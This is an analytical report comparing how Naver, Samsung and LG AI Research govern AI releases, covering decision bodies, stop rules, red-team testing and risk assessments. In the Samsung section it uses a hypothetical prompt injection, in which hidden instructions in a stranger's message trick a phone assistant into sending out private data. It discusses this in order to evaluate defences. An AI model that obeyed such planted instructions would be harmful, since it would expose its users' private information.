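ASF 2.0 does not explicitly repeal ASF Beta or keep it in force. The name suggests a replacement, and Naver writes about ASF Beta mostly in the past tense. Press reports in July also treated ASF 2.0 as a new version of the existing system. Lee called it an "updated version", 아시아투데이's *네이버, AI 안전성 체계 ‘ASF 2.0’ 공개…서비스 중심 관리* described it as an update with a wider scope, and 박 called it a reorganisation of the existing system. These reports all followed the same Naver announcement, so their agreement adds little evidence.

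In August 2026, Naver's AI safety policy page offered only ASF 2.0 for download. In September, the company published a progress report on how it was applying ASF 2.0 to real services (정, 2026, *네이버, AI 안전성 관리 체계 'ASF 2.0' 공개*).

However, 정 describes ASF 2.0 as covering the performance and risk level of models as well as the protection of users and services, which suggests that the older checks on models may have continued alongside it. The text of ASF 2.0 has no measure of a model's performance, so any such checks must be documented elsewhere.

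ASF Beta was also still on Naver's website in August 2026, in Korean and English. Its cover gives the original date of June 2024 but names the AI Safety Center as the document's manager, and Naver created that centre only in March 2026. Someone therefore updated the cover in 2026, which suggests that Naver had not abandoned the document. But the edit may have come before July, while ASF Beta was still the current version. Companies also leave old policies online as a record, and the text that NAVER (2024) posted on the blog of its CLOVA AI brand was still there in July 2026.

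ASF 2.0 has probably replaced ASF Beta as the framework that Naver's teams follow, so the older "do not deploy" rule should not count as current unless Naver confirms it. This uncertainty weakens the rule, because a reviewer who cited it against a launch would first have to persuade colleagues that the 2024 matrix still applied, while the service team could point to a newer matrix that doesn't include it.

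## Who decides at Naver, from service team to board

Naver has no written stop rule, so whether it holds back a risky service depends on who has the authority to refuse a launch. On paper, that authority belongs to the board of directors, which Naver calls the final decision-making body on AI safety. An executive, a working group and a safety centre sit between the board and the team that builds the service, but ASF 2.0 does not require a launch to wait for any of them.

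### From the Future AI Center to the AI Safety Center

Naver set up its Future AI Center in January 2024, directly under chief executive Choi Soo-yeon. The centre had about 100 members and was responsible for both advancing Naver's AI technology and making it safer, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon*. Its head, Ha Jung-woo, also led the AI Innovation Center at the subsidiary Naver Cloud. Combining these jobs could make a dispute over a launch awkward, but it meant that the person who heard about a risk understood the technology and could raise the risk directly with the chief executive.

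ASF Beta set out a three-step process that began with this centre, which brought teams together to discuss risks they had noticed in their own work. A risk management working group then chose which risks to raise with the board, and the board or its Risk Management Committee made the final decision. Naver described the process in three bullet points and promised to give the structure "concrete shape" later.

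In March 2026 Naver created the AI Safety Center and placed it under the Chief Corporate Responsibility Officer (CRO). Naver's ASF 2.0 describes the current structure in three layers and does not mention the Future AI Center.

| Layer | Who | Role |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Execution** | Service operations teams | Apply ASF 2.0 while planning and running services and developing models, following the Center's guidance |
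| **2. Management and support** | The CRO, with the risk management working group, and the AI Safety Center | Bring departments' views together, and support and train the service teams |
| **3. Oversight and final decisions** | The board of directors, with its Risk Management Committee | Make the final decision on AI safety matters under ASF 2.0 |

Service teams had no layer of their own in the 2024 chain. They are now the first layer, so the people who do the work are responsible for carrying out the framework, but they are also the people who want to launch. The description of the second layer is almost entirely about the Center. It lists no separate powers for the CRO or the working group, who would presumably have to handle a disagreement between the Center and a service team.

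### How a CHEC 2.0 consultation works

The Center and the service teams work together through CHEC 2.0 (Consultation on Human-centered AI's Ethics and Safety Considerations). Naver introduced the first CHEC in 2022 to apply its ethics principles to AI services. ASF Beta included a plan to build the safety framework into that process, and Naver did so two years later. The new version also covers the safety of models and services, and how Naver tells users about AI-generated content.

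ASF 2.0 has no flow chart of a consultation, but its parts fit together in roughly this order:

1. The service team plans a service with guidance from the AI Safety Center.
2. They use the risk taxonomy to list whom the service could harm and how, and add any risks that emerge during development.
3. They grade the service on the impact assessment matrix and set safety measures to match.
4. A safety evaluation tests whether the service works as intended and whether it produces harmful or inaccurate output.
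5. Naver determines whether the service meets its safety standards.
6. After launch, Naver continues to evaluate the service, using feedback from users, and adds newly discovered risks to the taxonomy.

The launch falls between the fifth and sixth steps. ASF 2.0 doesn't mention a signature, meeting or recorded approval at that point.

Naver has given one example of the process in use, its conversational search service, AI Tab. Lee reported that the company applied CHEC 2.0 to the service and reviewed safety at every stage from design to launch. The dates make this a poor test of the current structure. AI Tab's trial began in April 2026, a month after Naver created the AI Safety Center and three months before it published ASF 2.0. Naver had almost certainly begun designing the service before the Center existed, so other staff probably did the early review, perhaps using the original CHEC or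 a draft of the new one. Companies often, and reasonably, try out a procedure before they publish it.

Lee's article reports no findings from the review, no changes that the reviewers asked for and no effect on the launch date. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether AI Tab needed few changes or the reviewers had little power to demand them. A short account of one fault, its correction and any resulting delay would be much more informative. Naver may yet provide one, since it plans to use CHEC 2.0 for other AI services, before and after release.

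### Can a team launch over the Center's objection?

Teams probably have to take part in CHEC 2.0. Naver describes it as a "company-wide" structure for tracking AI use across all its services, which it could not do if teams could opt out. However, ASF 2.0 doesn't explicitly require a team to complete the consultation before launch, and it includes no penalty for a team that starts late or leaves out a feature.

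Suppose that after the consultation on the health-information service, the Center still wants the missing warnings about drug interactions added before launch, but the head of the service wants to launch now and add them in the next update. Under ASF 2.0, service teams apply the framework "in accordance with the guidance of the AI Safety Center". This requires more than listening to advice, so a head of service who ignored a clear instruction from the Center would arguably be breaking company policy.

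But "guidance" might only mean general instructions on how to use the taxonomy and the matrix. Even if it covers individual launches, ASF 2.0 has no rule that stops a launch while the two sides disagree or requires either side to escalate the case. The team could therefore launch over the Center's objection under the published text, which puts the Center in the advisory role, the second of the four grades of power. Naver may have an internal launch procedure that gives the Center more power.

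Naver deliberately chose a consultative process. It presented the original CHEC at an event at the UN's Geneva office in December 2024, and its press release contrasted the process with "unilateral inspections" (NAVER, 2024). Park Woo Chul, an attorney on the company's Policy and RM Agenda team, argued that ethics principles can become platitudes if people apply them without understanding the work on the ground. He said CHEC allowed collaboration "aligned with the needs of service managers".

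Park has a good argument for involving safety staff early. If the Center joins the health service during planning, it can persuade the team to check answers against a drug database while the design is still easy to change. An inspector who arrives two weeks before launch has fewer options, and teams may learn to tell inspectors as little as possible. Naver also says it worked extensively with academics, including Seoul National University's AI policy group, to make its principles practical.

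But a service manager's needs usually include meeting the launch date. Collaboration can settle most problems while both sides share the same goal, but when their goals differ, it matters who has authority over the release. Naver could keep the consultation throughout development and also require the Center's approval at the end. In the same press release, Ha credited the company with "effectively enforcing" realistic safety policies through close work with service teams, but he gave no example of Naver enforcing a policy against a team that disagreed.

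### The seven questions applied to Naver

| Question | Answer in Naver's documents | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What triggers a review? | CHEC 2.0 covers AI services from planning onwards, but there is no list of updates that require a new review | Fairly strong |
| 2. Who assesses the risk? | Service teams and the Center work together, and outside experts give advice | Unclear |
| 3. Who decides? | The board decides "AI Safety matters", but no one is named for an ordinary launch | Weak |
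| 4. Does the launch wait for approval? | The highest-risk services need an impact assessment first, with no mention of approval | Unknown |
| 5. Is there a stop rule? | None in ASF 2.0 | Weak |
| 6. Who can overrule the body, and does that leave a record? | The board has the last word, with no rule on overrides below it or on records | Unknown |
| 7. Whom do its members report to? | The Center is under the CRO, whose own superior ASF 2.0 does not identify | Fairly strong, if the CRO has no stake in launches |

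The first answer is weaker for models than for services. Teams that develop models belong to the first layer, so ASF 2.0 applies to them, but Naver describes CHEC 2.0 almost entirely in terms of services. When Naver Cloud publishes a model's weights for others to use, there may be no Naver service to consult about, so it isn't clear what would trigger a review.

The second and third answers both depend on who "we" is when NAVER writes that after a safety evaluation "we determine" whether a service meets the company's standards. ASF 2.0 does not specify whether this means the service team, the Center, the CRO or all of them together. For the health service, this might decide the outcome. The head of the service may consider an occasional missing warning acceptable because the service also tells people to ask a pharmacist, while the Center may consider it unacceptable because some people won't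 ask.

It also sets no deadline. Naver evidently intends the first evaluation to come before launch, since it promises further evaluations "even after launch", but the Center has no guaranteed time to study the results, so a team could finish testing on Monday and launch on Tuesday. A minimum review period would prevent this, and a maximum would keep the Center from delaying a launch indefinitely.

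ASF 2.0 prescribes no consequence if the service fails, so even a clear judgement by a named person might not change the launch date. Naver says it seeks advice from outside experts on safety evaluations and "key decision-making processes", but it doesn't name them or give them a vote.

### The working group's control over what the board sees

The risk management working group's main power is choosing what to raise with the board. Naver described this role only in ASF Beta. ASF 2.0 just names the group in brackets beside the CRO, though its role is presumably unchanged.

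Somebody has to choose which concerns reach the board, since directors cannot consider every one. But that choice also affects which launches go ahead. If the working group decides not to raise the health service, the directors never consider it, and the service team can launch it because no rule puts the launch on hold.

Neither version of the framework lists the group's members or the criteria it uses. If the heads of Naver's services sit on it, they could help decide whether the board hears objections to their own products. Members from legal affairs, security and risk management would raise less concern, but they would still depend on what the service teams and the Center told them. Naver also sets no time limit for the group, so even a case the group raised promptly could come too late to affect the launch.

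Two small changes would limit the working group's power without sending the board too many cases. Naver could let the head of the AI Safety Center take a serious objection directly to the Risk Management Committee. It could also regularly give directors a list of the cases the group decided not to raise, with a one-line explanation for each. Directors can already question management, but they are unlikely to ask about cases they haven't heard of.

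The CRO might be able to hold a launch while the working group considers it, which would put the second layer in the grade of bodies that can delay a launch. ASF 2.0 doesn't grant this power, so we don't know whether the CRO has it.

### How independent the AI Safety Center is

According to ASF 2.0, the Center "maintains its independence" while supporting and training service teams. Naver does not say whom the Center is independent of.

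The claim is plausible for the service teams. The Center belongs to a different part of the company and reports to someone whose title is about corporate responsibility, not products or sales. A second-line body in the three-lines model should have roughly this much independence. The arrangement is also an improvement on 2024, when the Future AI Center was responsible for both AI progress and AI safety.

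The Center is not independent of management, because the CRO is an executive. The move from the Future AI Center may have reduced the safety staff's influence, since the old center reported directly to the chief executive and the new one reports through the CRO. If the chief executive wanted the health service to launch, the CRO would decide how far to take the Center's objection.

Naver could support its claim by disclosing who appoints and dismisses the Center's head, who sets that person's pay, and whether the head can speak to directors without the CRO present. ASF 2.0 includes none of this information.

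Another difficulty is that the Center's staff advise service teams on safety measures during development and may later have to judge whether those measures are good enough. Someone who helped design the health service's drug warnings in March may be reluctant to call them inadequate in June. Naver could reduce this problem by assigning different Center staff to advise on a service and to evaluate it, but ASF 2.0 doesn't show whether it does.

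### What the board decides

The board has the most formal power, though NAVER describes its role most briefly. NAVER calls it "the final decision-making body for the AI Safety matters" that the framework covers. This probably means safety policy and the individual cases that the working group raises, because a broader reading would include every launch of an AI service, which is more than any board could handle.

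ASF 2.0 does not reserve the decision on any type of launch for the board, even in the highest-risk cell of the matrix. The board therefore belongs in the top grade, for bodies that decide, only in cases that reach it. It may hear about other launches afterwards or not at all.

Neither version of the framework names the members of the Risk Management Committee, specifies how often it meets or describes an AI case it has decided. ASF 2.0 also discloses no AI item on the committee's agenda in 2025 or 2026. The membership matters because a committee that includes the chief executive would find it harder to refuse a launch the chief executive wanted. Many launches could also fall between meetings if the committee meets infrequently.

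Naver says it regularly shares its safety work through publications such as the NAVER AI Safety Progress Report. It promises to cover "activities and outcomes", which need not include the board's decisions. The annual and corporate governance reports of a listed Korean company are more likely to list a board committee's members, meeting dates and agenda. They usually separate items reported to directors from items put to a vote. A committee vote on a named service before its launch would show that directors had used their power to decide, and had not just been informed about AI safety.

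It is also unclear which board would decide. The AI Safety Center belongs to the CRO's organisation at "Team NAVER", a name the company uses for itself and its affiliates, so its work may well extend to Naver Cloud. But ASF 2.0 refers to only one board, presumably the parent company's, and Naver Cloud has its own. If Naver Cloud were about to publish the weights of a dangerous model, Naver, as its parent, could presumably stop the release. ASF 2.0 does not explain how an objection from Naver Cloud's staff would reach the parent's directors in time.

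## Samsung's AI Governance Council and its chief executive's committee

Samsung Electronics' highest management body for AI is a committee chaired by a chief executive, who is also responsible for getting products to market. In Seoul, Samsung accepted the same stop rule as Naver, but its published safety framework doesn't include that rule or specify who decides whether a model may ship. Samsung also gives two different accounts of whether serious AI problems go to its directors or only to the chief executive.

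### The Council, the committee and the strategy team

Samsung's web page *Implementing our AI Ethics Principles*, updated on 26 June 2026, describes an AI Governance Council that includes the AI Strategy Team, Samsung Research (the company's research arm), the Compliance Team and other departments. The Council provides "support, education, and oversight" for AI development processes and developers' tools. Important issues go up to the AI Strategy Committee, which the chief executive chairs.

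The Council could oversee how teams develop AI, for example by making them all use a checklist, without ever reviewing or deciding on a particular product. Samsung lists no votes or meeting dates for the Council and doesn't require launches to wait for its approval. Based on the published text, it therefore belongs in the lowest grade, for bodies that inform, though it may do more in practice. Samsung (2026) reported in its annual sustainability report that it advised on 8,897 privacy cases in 2025. A similar figure for the Council would help show whether it handles individual products or only general rules.

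The chief executive's committee has far more power. Only the board could reverse its refusal of a launch, which would put it in the top grade for any case that reached it. But the power probably belongs to the chair personally. Samsung has two chief executives, Roh Tae-moon and Jun Young-hyun, and both the web page and the report refer only to "the CEO". According to a Samsung press release, Roh also heads the Device eXperience division, which sells the company's phones, televisions and home appliances. If Roh is the chair, he would rule on objections to features of phones that his own division wants to sell. He could stop a launch immediately, and would have good reason to if he feared a scandal, but the committee is unlikely to stop a launch that he wants.

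The AI Strategy Team plans AI strategy with smaller strategy groups in each business, runs the chief executive's committee, checks that teams follow the rules and sits on the Council. Under the safety framework, it also manages the safety processes. The same team therefore helps to plan where Samsung will use AI and is well placed to influence which safety concerns the chief executive discusses. Combining these roles saves time, but it mixes the first and second lines of defence.

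The Compliance Team is more independent of product plans. Its head attends every board meeting and reports major issues to the directors, which could let someone with an objection bypass the chief executive's committee. Samsung gives no example of anyone using this route for AI.

### From AI Ethics Council to AI Governance Council

The Council was previously called the AI Ethics Council and, on paper, reported to a more independent body. Samsung's *AI Ethics Principles*, an undated document that mentions mandatory training "since 2024", names Samsung Research and the Compliance Team as members of the Ethics Council, but not the AI Strategy Team. The Ethics Council reported important issues to the board's sustainability committee, which discussed them.

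Samsung doesn't give a date or a reason for the change in any of these documents. The change came after the undated document and no later than 26 June 2026. The previous year's sustainability report (Samsung, 2025) doesn't narrow this down, because it lists councils for privacy, security, quality and labour rights but no AI council under either name.

Samsung released its 2026 sustainability report on the day it updated the web page, according to 小泵 (2026) in *Samsung Electronics Releases 2026 Sustainability Report, Expanding Water Replenishment Efforts*, but the report and the page describe different reporting lines.

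| Document | Council's name | Where important issues go |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung's undated ethics document | AI Ethics Council | The board's sustainability committee |
| Samsung's web page, June 2026 | AI Governance Council | The chief executive's AI Strategy Committee |
| Samsung's sustainability report, June 2026 | AI Governance Council, with the old name in two places | The board's Sustainability Committee |

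The Korean original, Samsung's *삼성전자 지속가능경영보고서 2026* (2026), uses the new name throughout its AI chapter and also has the Council reporting to the board's committee, so a translation error doesn't explain the difference. The Council may report to both the board's committee and the chief executive's committee. According to the sustainability report, the two lead AI oversight together, so the web page may leave out the board's committee. Alternatively, the report may repeat an old reporting line.

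Difficult questions may now go to the chief executive's committee because the AI Strategy Team, which runs that committee, has joined the Council. The committee can also act on a product more easily than outside directors can. But if the web page describes the only remaining route, concerns that once went to those directors now go no higher than management.

### How Samsung tests a model

Samsung announced its *AI Safety Framework* in February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The five-page framework covers on-device AI, meaning models that run on a phone or appliance instead of a remote server. It has two processes, one for keeping track of data and models and one for testing.

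The first process begins before Samsung acquires any data. Staff specify the data they need and assess its quality and risks, then monitor the acquisition, verify the data and register it. They then track it using a standard record called a data card. Models have similar cards, along with a safety checklist and an assessment of fairness, transparency and accountability. Good records would let a reviewer trace a fault to its source, but they don't give the reviewer any power over a launch.

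The testing process has four phases. Suppose Samsung is developing a phone assistant that reads messages and books appointments, and that hidden instructions in a stranger's message can trick it into sending out private information.

1. **Planning.** The developers of the model and the wider system take part in an internal review that sets the threats to test, the scope and the resources. Messages from strangers should be on the list.
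2. **Analysis and design.** Staff assess the model's risks, choose public safety benchmarks (standard tests) and other models for comparison, and design hostile tests for the red team.
3. **Evaluation and testing.** The red team attacks the assistant by hand and with automated tools, in an environment isolated from the live product. The development team receives interim reports and gives feedback.
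4. **Operation and maintenance.** After the final report, the evaluation team plans a re-assessment to check that the faults have gone. Before that takes place, the development team chooses how to fix them.

Samsung's approach compares well with Naver's framework in some respects. Samsung commits to assessing every AI model and distinguishes the evaluation team from the development team, while Naver leaves unclear who judges a test result. Samsung's evaluators also retest a product after developers fix it, so the developers are not the only ones who judge whether the fix worked.

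Developers still influence the testing throughout. They help set the scope, which is sensible because they know the system best, but a team in a hurry could argue that messages from strangers are out of scope. Their feedback on interim reports is meant to correct "misalignments in the testing goals and results", which could mean repairing a badly designed test or talking the evaluators out of an inconvenient finding. The comparison with other models could also hide a flaw, because Samsung's assistant will look normal if every assistant on the market follows the hidden instructions.

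Under Samsung's framework, the development team considers repairs such as retraining the model or selecting a safer one, and "adopts the most appropriate one". Engineers are the right people to propose a repair, but the easiest repair may not be the safest, and the framework doesn't require the evaluators to agree to the choice. For the assistant, the developers might add a filter that catches the red team's examples when it would be safer to stop the assistant from acting on strangers' messages at all.

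The framework also has no rule for a model that fails its re-assessment, and it doesn't require re-assessment before launch. The phase's name, "operation and maintenance", suggests that the product may already be in use by then, but the option of selecting a safer model "to deploy" suggests that it isn't.

### What the framework leaves out

The framework sets none of the risk thresholds that the Commitments require. Its benchmarks measure toxicity, bias, truthfulness and reliability, but Samsung publishes no minimum score for release. The framework also has no stop rule and names no person or body that approves releases. Its short passage on governance puts the AI Strategy Team in charge of the processes, which is the closest it comes to naming a decision-maker.

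Samsung's ethics principles don't fill the gap. In the June 2026 version, Samsung promises "appropriate risk prevention in proportion to the level of risks AI may pose", but doesn't say who judges the level of risk or what happens if prevention fails. The firmest rule in these documents is a promise on Samsung's web page to discard any data that contains biased content. The documents specify no consequence for an unsafe model.

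On its web page and in its 2026 sustainability report, Samsung presents the framework as fulfilling the Seoul AI Business Pledge. Neither text mentions the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, although Samsung is still listed as a signatory. The timing fits the Commitments better, because they called for companies to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. Naming only the Pledge may be the writer's shorthand, but it suits Samsung, because a framework without thresholds or a stop rule can still satisfy the Pledge.

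### Small models on hundreds of millions of devices

Samsung's best defence is that it mainly ships small models that run on devices such as phones. These models, like Naver's small model for drones, fall well short of the frontier AI that the Commitments cover. A tool that summarises notes has little need for a threshold for help with biological weapons. Privacy, bias and vulnerability to attack are more realistic risks, and the framework covers them.

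For severe risks this is a good argument, and Samsung could have put it in the framework. A sentence on which capabilities would bring a model under the stop rule would have taken little effort and partly kept the promise. Without it, readers can't tell whether Samsung considered the question and set it aside. They also can't easily check that the models are small, because it isn't clear which version of Gauss is current.

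The argument works less well for ordinary harms. The title of Asia Business Daily's *Galaxy AI Devices to Reach 800 Million in Cumulative Shipments This Year* (2026) indicates the scale, and the article describes how Samsung presented its new Galaxy S26 phones as a step into "mobile agentic AI", meaning AI that carries out tasks for the user. A flaw in the message-reading assistant could affect a large share of Galaxy AI devices at once. Samsung could send out a fix, but it would protect only the people who installed it.

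Samsung's plans also go beyond small models on phones. Lee (2026) reported in *Roh Tae-moon* that the company will extend AI to tablets, PCs and wearables and is developing an AI operating system with Google. If a feature on such a device passes a difficult request to a larger model on a server, the framework's on-device scope may not cover that model. If the model belongs to Google, Samsung can't retrain it and can only choose a different model or hold the feature back. Holding it back requires someone at Samsung with the authority to refuse a launch.

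Samsung's factories are even further outside the framework's scope. In March, Samsung (2026) announced that it would turn all its manufacturing into "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030 and expand its use of AI agents there. The framework as written doesn't cover an agent that helps run a production line, because the agent isn't part of a consumer device. Factory safety rules may well cover it, and the risks are different, but the defence based on small consumer models doesn't apply.

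### The gate Samsung already has for hardware

Samsung has a written release gate for its physical products. Under its customer satisfaction certification, described in the 2026 report, Samsung evaluates a new product's performance, reliability and safety at each stage of development. "Only products that meet all evaluation criteria are released to the market," it writes. Dedicated company-wide teams lead a separate system of three gates, from early development to preparation for mass production.

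A Quality Innovation Committee meets monthly to review quality risks in new products. A chief executive chairs this committee too, and its members include the heads of the businesses, so it isn't independent of the people who want to sell the products. But its remit explicitly includes reviewing new products before launch, it has a fixed schedule, and the certification rule gives it a specific requirement to enforce. The AI Governance Council's published description includes none of these.

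The hardware gate might already catch some AI faults, such as the message flaw, if the certification's safety criteria cover an assistant's behaviour. Samsung doesn't publish the criteria, and its examples of components that need intensive safety checks are large batteries, power supplies and chargers. A software update can also add a new AI feature long after a phone has passed its last gate before mass production. Samsung may have a similar gate for software, but the report doesn't describe one.

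Samsung launches new phones every year under this release gate, so it would be hard for the company to argue that such gates are impractical in a fast-moving business. It could extend the certification to AI features by adding pass marks for the red team's tests and requiring the evaluation team's signature.

### Whether the directors see AI risks

Samsung's *Board Committees* lists six committees, which deal with management, audit, the nomination of independent directors, related-party transactions, pay and sustainability. None is specifically responsible for AI or for risk in general. Naver's AI framework, by comparison, includes its board's Risk Management Committee.

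The Sustainability Committee is the one Samsung connects with AI. It would be a fairly independent judge, since its members are the company's five independent directors. It could also act quickly. According to Samsung's *Sustainability Committee*, the committee must meet at least every half year, but its head can call a meeting at 24 hours' notice. Its listed duties concern sustainability policy and shareholder value and don't mention AI, though the board can delegate other matters to it.

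The committee's published agendas give little sign that it has used this position. It met nine times in 2024 and 2025, and none of the items was about AI. The directors heard about investor relations, European supply-chain rules, carbon targets and, in January 2025, the Quality Innovation Committee. Samsung's undated ethics document probably comes from this period, when the AI Ethics Council was supposed to be reporting important issues to these directors. Perhaps no issue was important enough, someone raised AI under another heading, or the reporting line existed mainly on paper. The agendas end in November 2025, so they don't show whether the Council has reported to the committee since then.

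The 2026 report gives the more favourable account, but its chart of sustainability bodies places the AI Governance Council among several specialist councils below two management councils, each led by the head of a division. Management passes matters from there to the directors "as needed". If AI concerns follow the chart, a problem with a phone feature would go through a council led by Roh before any independent director saw it. The report's AI chapter describes the Council's key issues going to the directors but does not mention this step, so the chart may not show the actual route.

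Samsung also has an outside body, the Samsung Compliance Committee, which began work in February 2020 and oversees legal compliance at eight companies in the Samsung group. It meets monthly, reviews matters such as donations and dealings between group companies, and takes reports of wrongdoing. Samsung's summary of the committee's work in 2025 mentions visits to sites in Eastern Europe and a compliance workshop but not AI, though a short summary could easily omit a discussion of it. The committee makes recommendations, which Samsung says it carries out faithfully, and the report doesn't mention any power to block a product.

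Samsung's compliance checks show the same gap. Its nine main inspections listed for 2025 cover subjects such as trade secrets, export controls and systems that process personal data. None is about AI, even though the Compliance Team sits on the AI Governance Council. The AI Basic Act took effect only in January 2026, so the 2026 list will better show whether the team has begun to check AI products.

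## LG AI Research's ethics committee and project assessments

Executives of LG AI Research sit on its AI Ethics Committee and have the final say on AI ethics. Every research project goes through a five-stage impact assessment, and LG publishes results from it, including the share of planned fixes that its teams did not make. LG has not published a rule requiring the committee's approval, or fixes to a model's most serious faults, before release.

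### The committee and the bodies around it

LG AI Research's *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics 2025*, published on 19 February 2026, describes three main bodies inside the laboratory and a working group that connects it with other LG companies.

| Body | Members | Role |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Ethics Committee** | Executives of the laboratory | Reviews ethical issues and makes the final decision |
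| **AI Ethics Office** | AI ethics experts | Plans and runs risk management, including the impact assessment |
| **AI Safety Task Force** | Ethics, model and service experts | Makes EXAONE models and services safer, and develops the risk taxonomy and filters |
| **AI Ethics Working Group** | Ethics officers from LG affiliates | Meets quarterly to discuss major issues and how to respond |

An AI Council of senior technology officers also appears at group level, but LG lists no duties for it.

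LG's organisation chart shows the committee making final decisions on ethical issues, but the accompanying text says it "sets the strategic direction", which it could do by approving a policy once a year without ever considering a particular model. LG doesn't specify which issues must go to the committee, who can send them there or whether a project stops while the committee decides. It also doesn't name the members or describe any decision they have made.

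If an objection to a release did reach the committee, a decision to block the release would probably stand. Its executives can move a deadline or tell a team to stop, and they know the models better than most outside directors would. No other body on the laboratory's organization chart can overrule them, so for any case it takes up, the committee belongs in the top grade, which is for bodies that decide.

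However, the executives also answer for the laboratory's results. The Asia Business Daily's *LG 'K-EXAONE' Passes Second Indigenous AI Foundation Model Assessment* reported that LG passed the second round of the government's foundation model contest in August 2026, and the executives have good reason to want to win the final round. They may well hold back a model that could embarrass LG, but if they want a release and the ethics staff object, the committee doesn't bring in anyone new to judge the dispute. Samsung's committee under its chief executive has the same weakness, while Naver at least names its board of directors as the final authority.

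It isn't clear which directors would be responsible at LG. The licence in LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026) names LG Management Development Institute as the model's licensor, so LG AI Research is probably part of that company. The ethics chart doesn't include the Institute's board. Someone with a serious objection could presumably approach that board or the group's leadership, but LG doesn't describe a procedure for doing so.

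The other bodies have less formal power. The Ethics Office looks like a second-line body because it reviews other people's projects. The Task Force, which LG launched in 2025, does mostly first-line work. Its ethics officers set standards, its researchers turn them into technical features, and its service managers report risks from the user's side. This work probably does more for safety than a late veto would, but the Task Force would be a poor judge of whether its own filters were good enough. The Working Group only consults, and its quarterly schedule is too slow for most launches.

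### The five stages of an assessment

LG piloted its AI Ethical Impact Assessment in 2022 and 2023 and extended it to all the laboratory's projects in 2024, according to LG AI Research's *Responsible AI*. The Asia Business Daily's *LG Presents AI Technology Enhancing Data Reliability at 'Paris AI Summit'* reported in February 2025 that the assessment is mandatory.

Suppose a team is training a model to rank reports from the public about dangerous roads and buildings, and most of its training examples come from cities. The example is close to a real use: LG AI Research says the Ministry of the Interior and Safety has selected its EXAONE 4.5 model to analyse more than 39,000 safety reports a day. The imaginary project would go through these stages:

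1. **Characteristic analysis.** A survey of the project gives a first estimate of its overall risk.
2. **Risk identification.** The team looks for problems with the data, the model, the wider system and the people affected, and writes them up as concrete scenarios. Here, the model might rank a failing rural bridge below a city pothole.
3. **Mitigation.** The team chooses measures against each risk, such as adding rural reports to the training data and testing the model on them separately.
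4. **Priority and assignment.** Each measure gets a priority, a person in charge and a deadline. The priorities are P0 (highest), P1 (high), P2 (mid-to-long term) and P3 (optional).
5. **Verification and documentation.** At the end of the project, LG records each measure as "implemented" or "not implemented".

Naming a person and a deadline is a strength, because everyone knows whom to ask if the rural reports are still missing. But LG doesn't specify who does the verification, and team members who checked their own work would have a reason to judge it leniently.

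LG's way of setting priorities is a bigger concern, because it considers both how significant an issue is and how complex it would be to resolve. A serious fault that needs a year's work could therefore be rated P2, "mid-to-long term", even though a serious fault with no quick fix is the best reason to delay a release. The chart beside this explanation shows only the level of risk, so teams may in practice rank by risk alone. LG publishes no criteria for P0 that would show which method they use.

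### The 219 risks of 2025

In 2025 LG assessed about 60 projects, identified 219 potential risks and reported that teams had implemented 82.19% of the measures against them. That percentage matches 180 of 219, which leaves 39 risks without the planned fix. LG publishes only percentages for each type of risk, but they fit the following counts exactly.

| Type of risk | Risks found | Measure implemented | Not implemented |
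|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 131 | 112 | 19 |
| System | 40 | 31 | 9 |
| Model | 28 | 23 | 5 |
| Stakeholders | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| **Total** | **219** | **180** | **39** |

LG doesn't break the 39 down by priority, so they could all be optional improvements, or several could be P0. The rate also measures whether a team did what it had planned, not whether the risk went away. Adding rural reports would count as implemented even if the model still ranked rural hazards too low.

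LG mainly explains the unfinished measures by saying that it postponed projects, carried the work over to a later phase or planned to do it in a follow-up project. It does not report stopping or delaying any project because of a risk that the assessment found, though such a risk might have caused a postponement.

In 2024, LG found 229 risks in more than 70 projects and reported an implementation rate of 80.97%. The rate rose by 1.22 percentage points the next year, but that is fewer than three of that year's 219 risks, too few to count as progress. The two rates may not be strictly comparable, because no whole number of risks out of 229 gives 80.97%, so LG must have used a slightly different total for the 2024 rate.

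The Asia Business Daily reported that LG had "identified and addressed" all 229 risks, but LG AI Research itself wrote that "not all issues have been resolved". LG deserves some credit for publishing its failure rate two years in a row, since it could easily have published only the number of risks it found.

Most of the risks are ordinary project problems. In 2025, 19% concerned data that didn't represent the people or situations the model would meet, 13% concerned copyright, and another 13% concerned poorly managed data preparation. These problems can do real harm, and copyright problems can cost LG money, but a good record on them is weak evidence of how LG would handle a model that gave dangerous help to an attacker.

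Unclear roles and responsibilities in developing, deploying and maintaining AI made up 14% of the risks in 2025, or about 31 cases, up from 8% in 2024. LG attributes the rise to its growing number of outside partnerships, and its teams responded by defining roles more clearly and holding regular progress meetings. The rise may partly reflect teams getting better at spotting the problem. Even so, if a partner deploys a model LG trained, both companies need to know in advance which of them can stop the launch.

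### Whether an open P0 item blocks a release

LG's published procedure gives P0 measures the highest priority but doesn't forbid a team to release a model before they are finished. Verification comes at the end of the project, which may be after the model is in use, and the procedure doesn't require anyone to approve the result before launch.

Deferring work to a later project makes sense in research, where a better dataset may only be ready for the next model. It is much riskier once a model is public. If the team ranking safety reports launched its model and left the rural data to a follow-up project, the fault would affect people in the countryside until the next version.

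A P0 deadline could work like a release gate if the team set it before launch and a manager refused to launch without the fix. An LG scientist quoted in the accountability report praised the process but acknowledged that the assessment "may seem burdensome if performance alone is prioritized". A team under pressure to release a model is likely to prioritise performance. The procedure gives the Ethics Office no stated power to stop that team, so the Office can at most advise on releases.

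LG can reasonably argue that a release gate would be pointless for many of its 60 or so projects, because they probably end in a research paper or a prototype. It would need the gate only for projects that end in a public model or service. For those, it could, for example, require the Ethics Office to confirm every P0 measure before release and allow only the committee to waive one, in writing.

### How LG tested K-EXAONE

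K-EXAONE is the best public example of how these arrangements apply to a model. It has 236 billion parameters and took about 1.5 × 10²⁴ calculations to pre-train. LG AI Research's *LG Rolls outs 'K-EXAONE'* (2026) announced its public release on 12 January. Jinsik Lee, head of the EXAONE Lab, said there that the team had built this first version under tight limits on time and infrastructure, using only about half of its available data.

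LG's safety work on the model started from a list of possible harms called the Korea-Augmented Universal Taxonomy. It has 226 categories in four domains:

- **Universal human values** (55 categories), such as encouraging self-harm or violating privacy.
- **Social safety** (75), such as spreading misinformation or helping with crime.
- **Korean sensitivity** (60), such as distorting history or inflaming disputes about North Korea.
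- **Future risk** (36), such as getting round AI safeguards or losing control of an AI.

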